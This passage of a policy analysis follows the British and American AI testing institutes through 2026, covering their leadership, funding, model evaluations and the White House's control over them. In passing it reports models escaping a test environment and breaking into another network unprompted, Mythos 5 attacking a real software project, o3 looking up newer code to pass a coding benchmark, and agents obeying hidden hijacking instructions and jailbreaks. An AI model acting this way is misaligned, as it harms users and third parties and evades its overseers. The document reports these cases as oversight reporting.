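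The institute's leadership has changed almost completely. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director in autumn 2025, replacing Oliver Ilott as head of the institute. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* said the appointment appeared to cement the focus on national security. It may well have strengthened ties with the intelligence agencies, but the institute's published work did not narrow to misuse. Of the 18 posts on loss of control, 12 appeared under Beaumont, between October 2025 and July 2026.

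Ilott had moved up to interim director general for AI in the technology department. His brief, set out in *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, covered both the institute and "AI opportunities", which made him responsible for both testing the technology and promoting it.

In August 2026 Henry de Zoete became director and Beaumont returned to GCHQ, as UKTN reported in *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete had advised the Prime Minister on AI in 2023 and 2024, when he led the work on setting up the institute and on the Bletchley summit. According to his official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, he had spent the five months before his appointment as the technology department's adviser on investment and AI. The return of a founder makes a deliberate change of purpose less likely, though his previous job shows how closely the institute is connected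 to the officials who seek investment.

Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. He had been head of safety in the taskforce that preceded the institute and later helped run its research unit, according to *Nate Burnikell*.

For a year the institute also had direct access to Downing Street through Jade Leung, its chief technology officer. She became the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025 and divided her time between the two jobs, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI Adviser* (2025). She gave up both at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Irving is also leaving as chief scientist, so the institute has had to replace most of its senior technical leadership in the months after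 its worst security failure.

### Access to unreleased models

The institute's access deepened for most of this period. In November 2025 it reported on tests of three Claude models, one of them before release. By July 2026 it was also testing whether attacks could evade the internal monitors that AI companies use to catch misbehaving systems. Examining a company's own defences goes further than the access to models that the founders had asked for.

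None of this had a basis in law, and in September 2026 the White House showed how quickly it could stop. The Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The stated aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*).

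Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute while giving some American organisations access to it. The journalist Ross Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model.

The administration then reversed its position, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri counted 17 days of interruption and concluded that the institute could no longer take its privileged access for granted. The institute had broken no agreement and lost no funding, but at least one company had apparently complied with the US government's request, and British ministers had no legal power to insist on access.

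### How findings travel, and who must act

The institute has published test results on named models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, including unflattering ones, although Kyle had said in Munich that Britain could not discuss test results publicly. It still holds back its full methods and most of its work on biology. Its Red Team sends its findings directly to companies, British officials and allied governments, according to the institute's *Expression of Interest*.

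Some of those findings also appear in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by the US centre. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the technology department's annual report, write that the institute found dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released.

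The cards show that the developers received the institute's criticism, and the institute says it works with companies on improvements. They are much weaker evidence that its tests have changed whether or when a company released a model. Both companies released these models, and Mythos 5 later attacked the software project in July.

The institute has more influence inside government than outside it. Transformer judged it to have more influence across government than the US centre. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use advanced AI, and with the Home Office and the police on how criminals might use it. These agencies can prepare for a dangerous model, for example by fixing weak systems before attackers find them, but they cannot make its developer change it.

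The institute gave its most prominent warning at the end of November 2026, when de Zoete and Burnikell briefed the prime minister on the growing risks in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof the methods will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

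Burnham had the letter published on 30 November and responded the same day. He warned in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) that AI systems might soon improve themselves with little or no human involvement. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

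This warning concerned loss of control, the subject the institute had supposedly given up, and it prompted the prime minister to act. He pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the risks, called on developers to be open about them, and offered the institute's help with independent evaluation. The legislation he promised that day tightens cyber security rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers, but developers remain free to decline the institute's tests or to release a model against its advice.

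## The US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025

The British government renamed its institute and later gave it more money. The American institute faced more upheaval between January and June 2025. The executive order that had led to its creation was revoked, its first director left, and for about two weeks it seemed likely to lose most of its staff.

### From the repealed order to the new name

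President Trump repealed Biden's order on AI on his first day in office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips*. The repeal removed the basis for the planned reporting rule on large training runs. It did not abolish the institute, as Meyer (2025) notes in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*.

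Kelly left as director on 5 February, and Insurance Journal (2025) reported that her departure left the institute's direction under Trump unclear. NIST's director had stepped down at the start of the year, so both bodies lacked a permanent head. Axios (2025) noted that the institute's staff were not invited to the Paris summit that month.

On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs. Meyer put the number at up to 500 of roughly 3,400 people. Federal employees are typically on probation for their first year, and the institute was so new that most of its staff were still on probation. Axios could not tell whether the administration objected to their work or just found them easiest to fire. Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, told Meyer that the country would lose the "eyes and ears" it needed to spot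 nuclear and biological risks.

The actual cuts were much smaller. NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees on 3 March, according to Axios (2025). None were technical staff, and 42 worked in the offices handling semiconductor subsidies. The institute's testers kept their jobs in this round, so Axios's description of the institute as "gutted" two weeks earlier was premature.

That same month, NIST reportedly changed the terms for outside scientists who work with the institute. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science*, cited a Wired report that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of these partners, and had told them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". The previous agreement had encouraged them to look for bias and discrimination in what models produce. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy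 interplay of science, politics*, also observed that Trump's directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners.

Smith's complaint was about fairness. For catastrophic risk, the removal of "AI safety" matters more, because researchers who study loss of control usually use that term for their field. Still, NIST had changed a list of partners' skills, which is weaker evidence of drift than a change in the institute's own tests would be. Another sign that the partners' work suffered is that NIST announced in 2026 that it was "restarting" their group on chemical and biological security, so the group must have stopped meeting at some point.

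On 3 June, Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He had praised NIST's scientists at his confirmation hearing in January, and he wanted a "light-touch model" for AI, like the standards that had worked in cybersecurity. Members of Congress had also sought a new name. Representative Jay Obernolte had said in February that he would reintroduce a bill to call the body the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, and Axios reported that lawmakers from both parties had supported renaming it before.

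### The old mission and the new one

Lutnick set out the new mission in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The table compares that statement with the 2023 founding announcement and the strategic vision the department released in May 2024.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Lead government efforts on "AI safety and trust" | Serve as industry's "primary point of contact" for testing and joint research |
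| Guiding idea | Beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety depends on science | "Evaluate and enhance" American innovation while keeping systems secure |
| Testing | The most advanced models | Capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
| Standards | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary standards and security guidelines |
| Other countries | Cooperation with their institutes | Opposition to "burdensome" foreign rules, and US dominance of international standards |
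| Adversaries' models | Not in the founding announcement | Tests for backdoors and foreign influence, and assessments of international competition |

Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", but that their systems would remain secure by national security standards. Carvao (2025), at Harvard's Kennedy School, called this language somewhat contradictory. Lutnick's criticism was also misplaced, because the institute's guidance had always been voluntary.

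Much of what "innovation" added was less new than it sounded, because Kelly had already dealt directly with the companies. But making CAISI their main contact in government gives its managers another reason to keep the companies happy.

The instruction to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad is a real change, and it fits badly with testing. If CAISI found that an American model could help a novice make a pathogen, foreign regulators would have a strong argument for strict rules, which CAISI's mandate might require it to oppose. Its officials could still report the result honestly, but they would have a reason to keep it quiet that the institute's founders had not given them.

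CAISI kept the tests for misuse. Lutnick named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and told CAISI to work on evaluations with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. His word "demonstrable" may mean only that testers should start with risks they can measure, which is sensible. But it could also exclude loss of control, because much of the evidence for it then came from staged experiments such as the simulated trading firm. Lutnick did mention "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems.

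### The tasks in the AI Action Plan

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the White House gave CAISI a much longer list of tasks in its AI Action Plan. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), names the centre in more than a dozen recommendations. The think tank IFP notes that these have no legal force because they use "should" rather than "shall" for what agencies do.

CAISI's best-known task under the plan was to study frontier models from China for censorship and for agreement with "Chinese Communist Party talking points", and to publish the results "as appropriate". The task appears under a heading about free speech and American values. In the same part of the plan, the White House told NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on security and technology,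 noted that the guide does not specifically mention misinformation.

Another part of the plan is much closer to the founders' purpose. CAISI was to lead tests of frontier systems, in partnership with their developers, for whether they could help with cyber-attacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The White House reasoned that American models were ahead, so the dangers found in them would probably show what foreign adversaries would have later. Americans for Responsible Innovation said this acknowledged what many experts fear. Rivalry with other countries is the main concern in this reasoning, but it leads to the same tests of American models that a safety institute would want to run.

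The plan still addressed loss of control, though indirectly. It proposed a programme, led by the defence research agency DARPA in collaboration with CAISI, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), systems for controlling AI, and resistance to attack. The stated reason was that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence, but researchers worried about loss of control want much of the same work.

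CAISI was also to help other agencies run their own tests, set security standards for data centres, protect companies from spies and disloyal employees, prepare for AI incidents, contribute to intelligence on foreign AI projects and recruit leading researchers.

CAISI had very little money for these tasks. According to IFP, it had about $15 million for fiscal year 2026, made up of an appropriation of up to $10 million and part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimated that the full list of tasks would cost at least $84 million a year, and that a limited version with basic evaluations and standards would cost $26 million. IFP wants Congress to spend more, and its estimates depend on its own assumptions about staffing. In its limited version, CAISI could test models for weapons risks and Party propaganda but could not take part in the DARPA programme. A lack of funding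 might therefore lead CAISI to give up its work on controlling AI systems, even if nobody ordered it to.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the testers compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Some of the 19 benchmarks they used were public, and CAISI had built the others with universities and federal agencies.

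The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. DeepSeek also lost its price advantage in CAISI's comparison, where one American model cost 35% less on average to reach a similar level across 13 benchmarks. *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (Axios, 2025) identified that model as GPT-5-mini.

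The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In a hijacking attack, someone hides malicious instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as a web page or email, and the agent may obey them instead of its user. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

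When the testers also used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. On a set of politically sensitive questions, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as the American models. CAISI also found that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

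Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The scores do not support a claim that sweeping. In December, CAISI published scores on eight benchmarks in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and V3.1 scored 40%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, the best American score was 90.2% and V3.1 scored 89%. V3.1 also beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's own downloadable model, on every benchmark except the two cyber ones. A company wanting a model to run on its own computers might reasonably have preferred V3.1 for its capability, though perhaps not for its security.

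Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation a "hit piece". He develops open models, including some with no built-in refusals, and disclosed that interest. He mainly objected that CAISI had blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's own service, which sends data to China, and running a downloaded model, which need not send data anywhere. He stressed that CAISI had found no backdoor or spyware. He also criticised CAISI for using private benchmarks that outsiders cannot reproduce, for not comparing DeepSeek with other open models such as Llama and Mistral, and for not testing American models for American bias.

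Hartford was right that a downloaded model doesn't send data to Beijing, but the hijacking results concern a different risk. An agent that obeys a stranger's hidden instructions can give away its user's passwords even when it runs on the user's own computer. Hartford also overlooked gpt-oss, an open American model that CAISI included in its evaluation, although NIST's press release gives only a combined jailbreak figure for the American models.

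Private benchmarks are harder to manipulate, which is also why the British institute keeps its methods confidential. But readers then have to trust the testers, which is harder when a minister presents the results as a national victory. I think Hartford's strongest point is the objection about bias, because a test that looks only for the Chinese government's narratives can't detect propaganda from anywhere else.

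The cyber scores were probably the most useful results for assessing catastrophic risk, because they help show what an attacker could do with a model that no company can withdraw. The jailbreak figure is less informative because users can remove the safeguards from any downloadable model. NIST's release gives no results on biological or chemical weapons, though both were on Lutnick's list.

The December evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was shorter and much less boastful. CAISI called the model the most capable from China at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Its answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. This suggests that Americans who use the model in English have less to fear from its politics than the headlines about DeepSeek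 implied. The centre also did not always favour American products. In 2026 NIST published scores showing that a newer DeepSeek model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a mathematics benchmark.

### Continuity or a turn towards China

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who had warned in February that cuts at NIST would be "a gift to China", welcomed the June announcement. He attributed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" to support from both parties, industry and the public, MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He thought CAISI's attention to security flaws and to both domestic and foreign models showed that the administration saw innovation and security as compatible. But he said lawmakers still had to give CAISI enough resources and authority.

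Others thought the institute's purpose itself had changed. In July, Carvao (2025) described the renaming as a pivot away from reducing long-term risks and towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Hartford considered the center's evaluation of DeepSeek to be industrial policy presented as security research.

By December 2025 the evidence supported Carson's view of the mandate and the critics' view of the published work. CAISI was still instructed to test both American and foreign models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. But NIST's list of the centre's output puts the joint pre-deployment tests with Britain under the old institute's name. The evaluations of particular models that CAISI published under its new name in 2025 were of Chinese models, which it compared with American models that had already been released.

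CAISI may still have been testing unreleased American models. The list includes a notice about its collaboration with leading American developers, and the centre could report its findings to them privately. Its access still depended on voluntary agreements, as in 2024. But people outside government and the companies had less evidence about what the next American model might do before its public release, although they could read how DeepSeek's models compared with GPT-5.

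CAISI's technical work went beyond rivalry with China. Its staff studied hijacking as a general weakness of AI agents, and NIST called it a key area of focus. They also looked for cheating in standard tests of coding ability. In 2 of 498 tasks, OpenAI's o3 model looked up a newer version of the code it was supposed to repair, according to NIST. No other model in that comparison did so, including the DeepSeek model. Such checks make later warnings about models from any country more reliable.

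NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also invited experts to help the centre carry out the Action Plan as federal employees or guest researchers. The centre had kept its technical staff through the March cuts, but the plan required far more staff than its budget could pay for.

A bad result on an American model still did not require anyone to act. CAISI had a more receptive audience for its findings on Chinese models. After the DeepSeek report, Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped it would win more bipartisan support for a bill to keep DeepSeek off government devices.

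## The US centre in 2026: halted reports, classified testing and White House direction

The US centre, CAISI, began 2026 with more tasks than it could fund and no power over the companies whose models it tested. In April Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Mythos, a model that could find security flaws in software. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) explains that banks, hospitals and utilities could use such a model to repair their systems, while attackers could use it to freeze payments or shut down hospitals. Senior officials now wanted a say in who tested American models and who saw the results. CAISI kept testing models but lost much of its control over what happened to its findings.

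### Two directors gone by July

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director that same month, and the White House removed him after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted once they realised he had worked at Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the episode more mildly, as a change of plan.

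In February the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge later found the label unconstitutional, according to the Brennan Center.

There was a reasonable case against Burns, since he would have been testing his former employer's models. But Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Either way, the removal showed his successors that the White House could overrule the Commerce Department on who ran the centre.

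Chris Fall took over and resigned three months later, on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who had been director of NIST for less than three weeks, became acting head, and the department expected to name a permanent head within weeks. It had not done so by 8 November, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

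### More access, then a deleted announcement

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced on 5 May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before release and study them afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) also reported.

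The announcement showed that CAISI had privately tested American models, which had been unclear from its 2025 publications, all on Chinese models. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. Because that total is "to date", it may include work done under Biden.

The agreements' terms were good by the standards of voluntary testing. Developers frequently supplied model versions with weakened safeguards or none, and the British institute also wants this access. The agreements allowed testing on classified systems, and specialists from other agencies could take part and give feedback through a taskforce that CAISI convened.

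Six days later the page was gone. Rozen (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that the link first produced an error message and then led to the centre's own site. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House answered her request for an explanation.

Deleting an announcement does not cancel an agreement, and nobody has reported that the companies withdrew. One plausible explanation for the deletion is that officials had not decided who would be in charge. That month, Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku described an administration sharply split over a plan to give the intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating models (*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*).

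### The June order

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that largely settled the dispute in favour of other agencies. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) until 1 August to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that designation.

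The order required the same agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If the model does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it creates no power to require a licence or clearance before release. The result appears to be the White House framework that only participating companies may read.

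Commerce has a smaller role. The three agencies must consult the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director, and the text does not mention CAISI. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, notes that the consultation requirement was missing from the May draft, which also gave the government 90 days. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI czar in March, reportedly dropped his opposition after the period was cut to 30 days.

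Based on the British institute's timings, 30 days would be enough for the automated tests and a week or two of manual testing, but would leave little room for several weeks of expert red-teaming. The 30 days is also a maximum, so a company may offer less. The Brennan Center asked what happens if the testers run out of time or disagree with the developer about a fix. The arrangement is voluntary, so the developer could apparently release the model anyway, though it might fear retaliation.

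Involving the NSA makes sense because it knows far more than a standards agency about how states attack networks. CISA and the Treasury are harder to defend as testers. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The Treasury knows the banking system's weaknesses but, in the Brennan Center's view, lacks the expertise to lead on AI risk across government. Some officials complained to the Wall Street Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

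The order's main limitation for catastrophic risk is that it covers cyber capability but not biological weapons, chemical weapons or loss of control. Nobody withdrew CAISI's 2025 instructions on biological and chemical weapons, so its formal mandate survived. But the order put other agencies in charge of cyber, the severe risk on which the centre had published most.

### What the halt on reports covered

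A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect. CAISI was to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story, which relied on unnamed sources.

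A reasonable argument for some secrecy is that a detailed account of what Mythos can do might help an attacker decide what to try. But this is a stronger reason to remove details from a report than to have no report.

Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let publication resume "to the extent possible". In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he praised the NSA's expertise but argued that published findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

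At least three pieces of work came out after the instruction, so the AP's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad.

The first was a 21-page report on GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July but cites a company valuation from 17 July, so it must have been published or revised after that. The testers judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model at its release, and close in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. Its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models, and it never refused to help an agent develop a cyber exploit. For comparison, the report also gives scores for three named American models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

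On 23 July CAISI and the British institute published a joint test of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download by 27 July. Much of the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is based on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model receives the vulnerable version and the patch that repairs it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code on the target.

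| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench, flaws on which the model could run any code | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated company network, average step reached out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Shen (2026) gives the American average on ExploitBench in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* and points out that the American models are unnamed. CAISI had named them in its GLM-5.2 report. Officials may have become stricter within a few weeks, or the testers may have had models that were not yet public.

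Kimi K3 was well behind, but its result is still worrying because it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, and the testers had built in a route for the attacker, so the result applies more to small, poorly protected companies than to well-guarded ones.

The third piece was DualChem, a benchmark that CAISI's staff developed with Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests for governments and businesses. They had signed a research agreement in February 2025, before the centre's first change of name, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), DualChem has 600 questions about topics such as molecular design and synthesis, which experts chose because the answers could be used for good or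 harm. Older tests had mostly used openly harmful requests.

Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it and published the results on 28 October. The models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. Their judgements of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts', and when they identified a possible danger they usually answered anyway. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such relationship.

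This is useful evidence about safeguards, because a would-be poisoner can easily phrase a request as ordinary chemistry. It is weaker evidence about what a novice could do with the answers, because testing that requires a trial with people. Scale also hopes to build more such tests for the government, so it has an interest in presenting the first as a success.

CAISI's 2026 results include no public report devoted to an American model. The centre had published none in 2025 either, so the halt prevented possible reports more than it ended an established practice. The 2026 results also include no measurements of Chinese propaganda, which the centre had reported for DeepSeek and Kimi K2. That omission means little for the Kimi K3 test, which dealt only with cyber, but the GLM-5.2 report was much broader and still had no section on censorship or Party narratives.

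Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained about this omission in a letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish such findings "as appropriate", which allowed officials to decide that publication was no longer appropriate.

The halt therefore seems to have covered the centre's reviews of American models and, in practice, its propaganda results. CAISI could still publish on the technical abilities of Chinese models, and a private partner could publish a benchmark. Alternatively, the White House may have partly relented after Budd released his letter, eight days before the date on the GLM-5.2 report. Either way, the public learned more in 2026 about the dangers of Chinese models than about those of the stronger American ones.

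### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed compulsory licensing, his Commerce Department used a different law to impose it on Anthropic. The department told the company to suspend access to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours, according to a letter from five senators published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026).

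The department apparently used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Four House members, two from each party, believed the department had relied on a rule about military intelligence. In their own letter, published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), they asked which technical evaluations supported the decision, who had carried them out, and whether other models could do the same things.

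The senators wrote that the government first gave no specific reason and later described a narrow jailbreak. According to the Brennan Center, another company had apparently told officials that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. On 26 June the department let a defined group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June after discussions with the administration, which later approved it.

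CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model only days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. But in Transformer's account, the centre played only a minor part in both decisions. They depended on a contest between people with access to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) adds that Wiles had not usually been involved in AI policy but was receptive to Bessent's concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector.

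This account comes from journalists' sources, and CAISI's test results are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the results supported the ban, contradicted it or arrived too late. If the centre had been free to publish even a summary, Congress could have compared the evidence with the decision.

The episode showed that the US government can delay or block a release through a bureau in the same department as the centre, although the centre itself still cannot. No rule connects testing to the use of that power. The bureau acted before the classified tests could have existed, used criteria it had not published, and reversed its decision after 18 days of private negotiation.

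The senators accepted that the security concerns may have been real, but objected that unpredictable restrictions could push customers towards Chinese models. They noted that the share price of one Chinese developer under US trade restrictions had roughly doubled after the suspension. A share price is weak evidence of customers' plans, but the concern is fair, because a hospital that builds its defences around a model needs some idea of when it might lose access.

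The controls also addressed only the danger that worried officials, foreigners misusing the models. Four weeks after the controls ended, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during the British institute's test, with no foreign adversary involved. Also in July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network without being told to.

### The September accord and another new name

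By September, the run of incidents had made loss of control hard for the White House to ignore. On the 29th Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company training and deploying frontier models should have:

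1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from breaking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

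The accord is broader than the June order because it covers biological and chemical risks and models that act against their developers' intentions. If the companies followed all of the accord's terms, a safety team that found a serious fault could report it to the board without going through the managers responsible for the product.

But the companies face no penalty if they don't. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. The AP found in November that his administration had not said how it would monitor them. The four layers also include no role for the government's own testers, although CAISI already had agreements with four of the six signatories.

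Its supporters disagreed about how much it had achieved. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text leaves open the possibility that laws will eventually follow.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's general page on AI, last edited the next day, is now titled *Super intelligence*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name Reuters was using by 12 October. Unlike the June 2025 renaming, this one came with no reported change to the centre's mission. It followed a government-wide change of vocabulary and is not evidence of drift.

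### How far its funding trails Britain's

In November the AP put the American centre's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer had put it at slightly more than one-sixth. The two estimates are based on different funding, so they conflict much less than they seem to.

The AP counted only the centre's $10 million a year from Congress. Transformer added half of the centre's two-year federal loan, for a total of $15 million. At an assumed $1.33 to the pound, the British institute's £66 million is about $88 million, which is 8.8 times the AP's figure for the centre and 5.9 times Transformer's. The AP's ratio therefore probably reflects a slightly lower British figure or a different exchange rate.

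A ratio of six to one better reflects what the two bodies can spend this year, but eight or nine to one better reflects what their governments have committed for the longer term, because the loan runs out. Britain promised another £120 million in October, which will widen the gap unless Congress responds with more funding.

### Closer to the White House

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). That month he also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI czar. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. By 8 November, two former officials had told the AP that the centre's officials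 had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre remained part of the Commerce Department.

The idea predated the autumn. A Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around the time Burns was removed. A White House official said problems coordinating with Commerce had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made.

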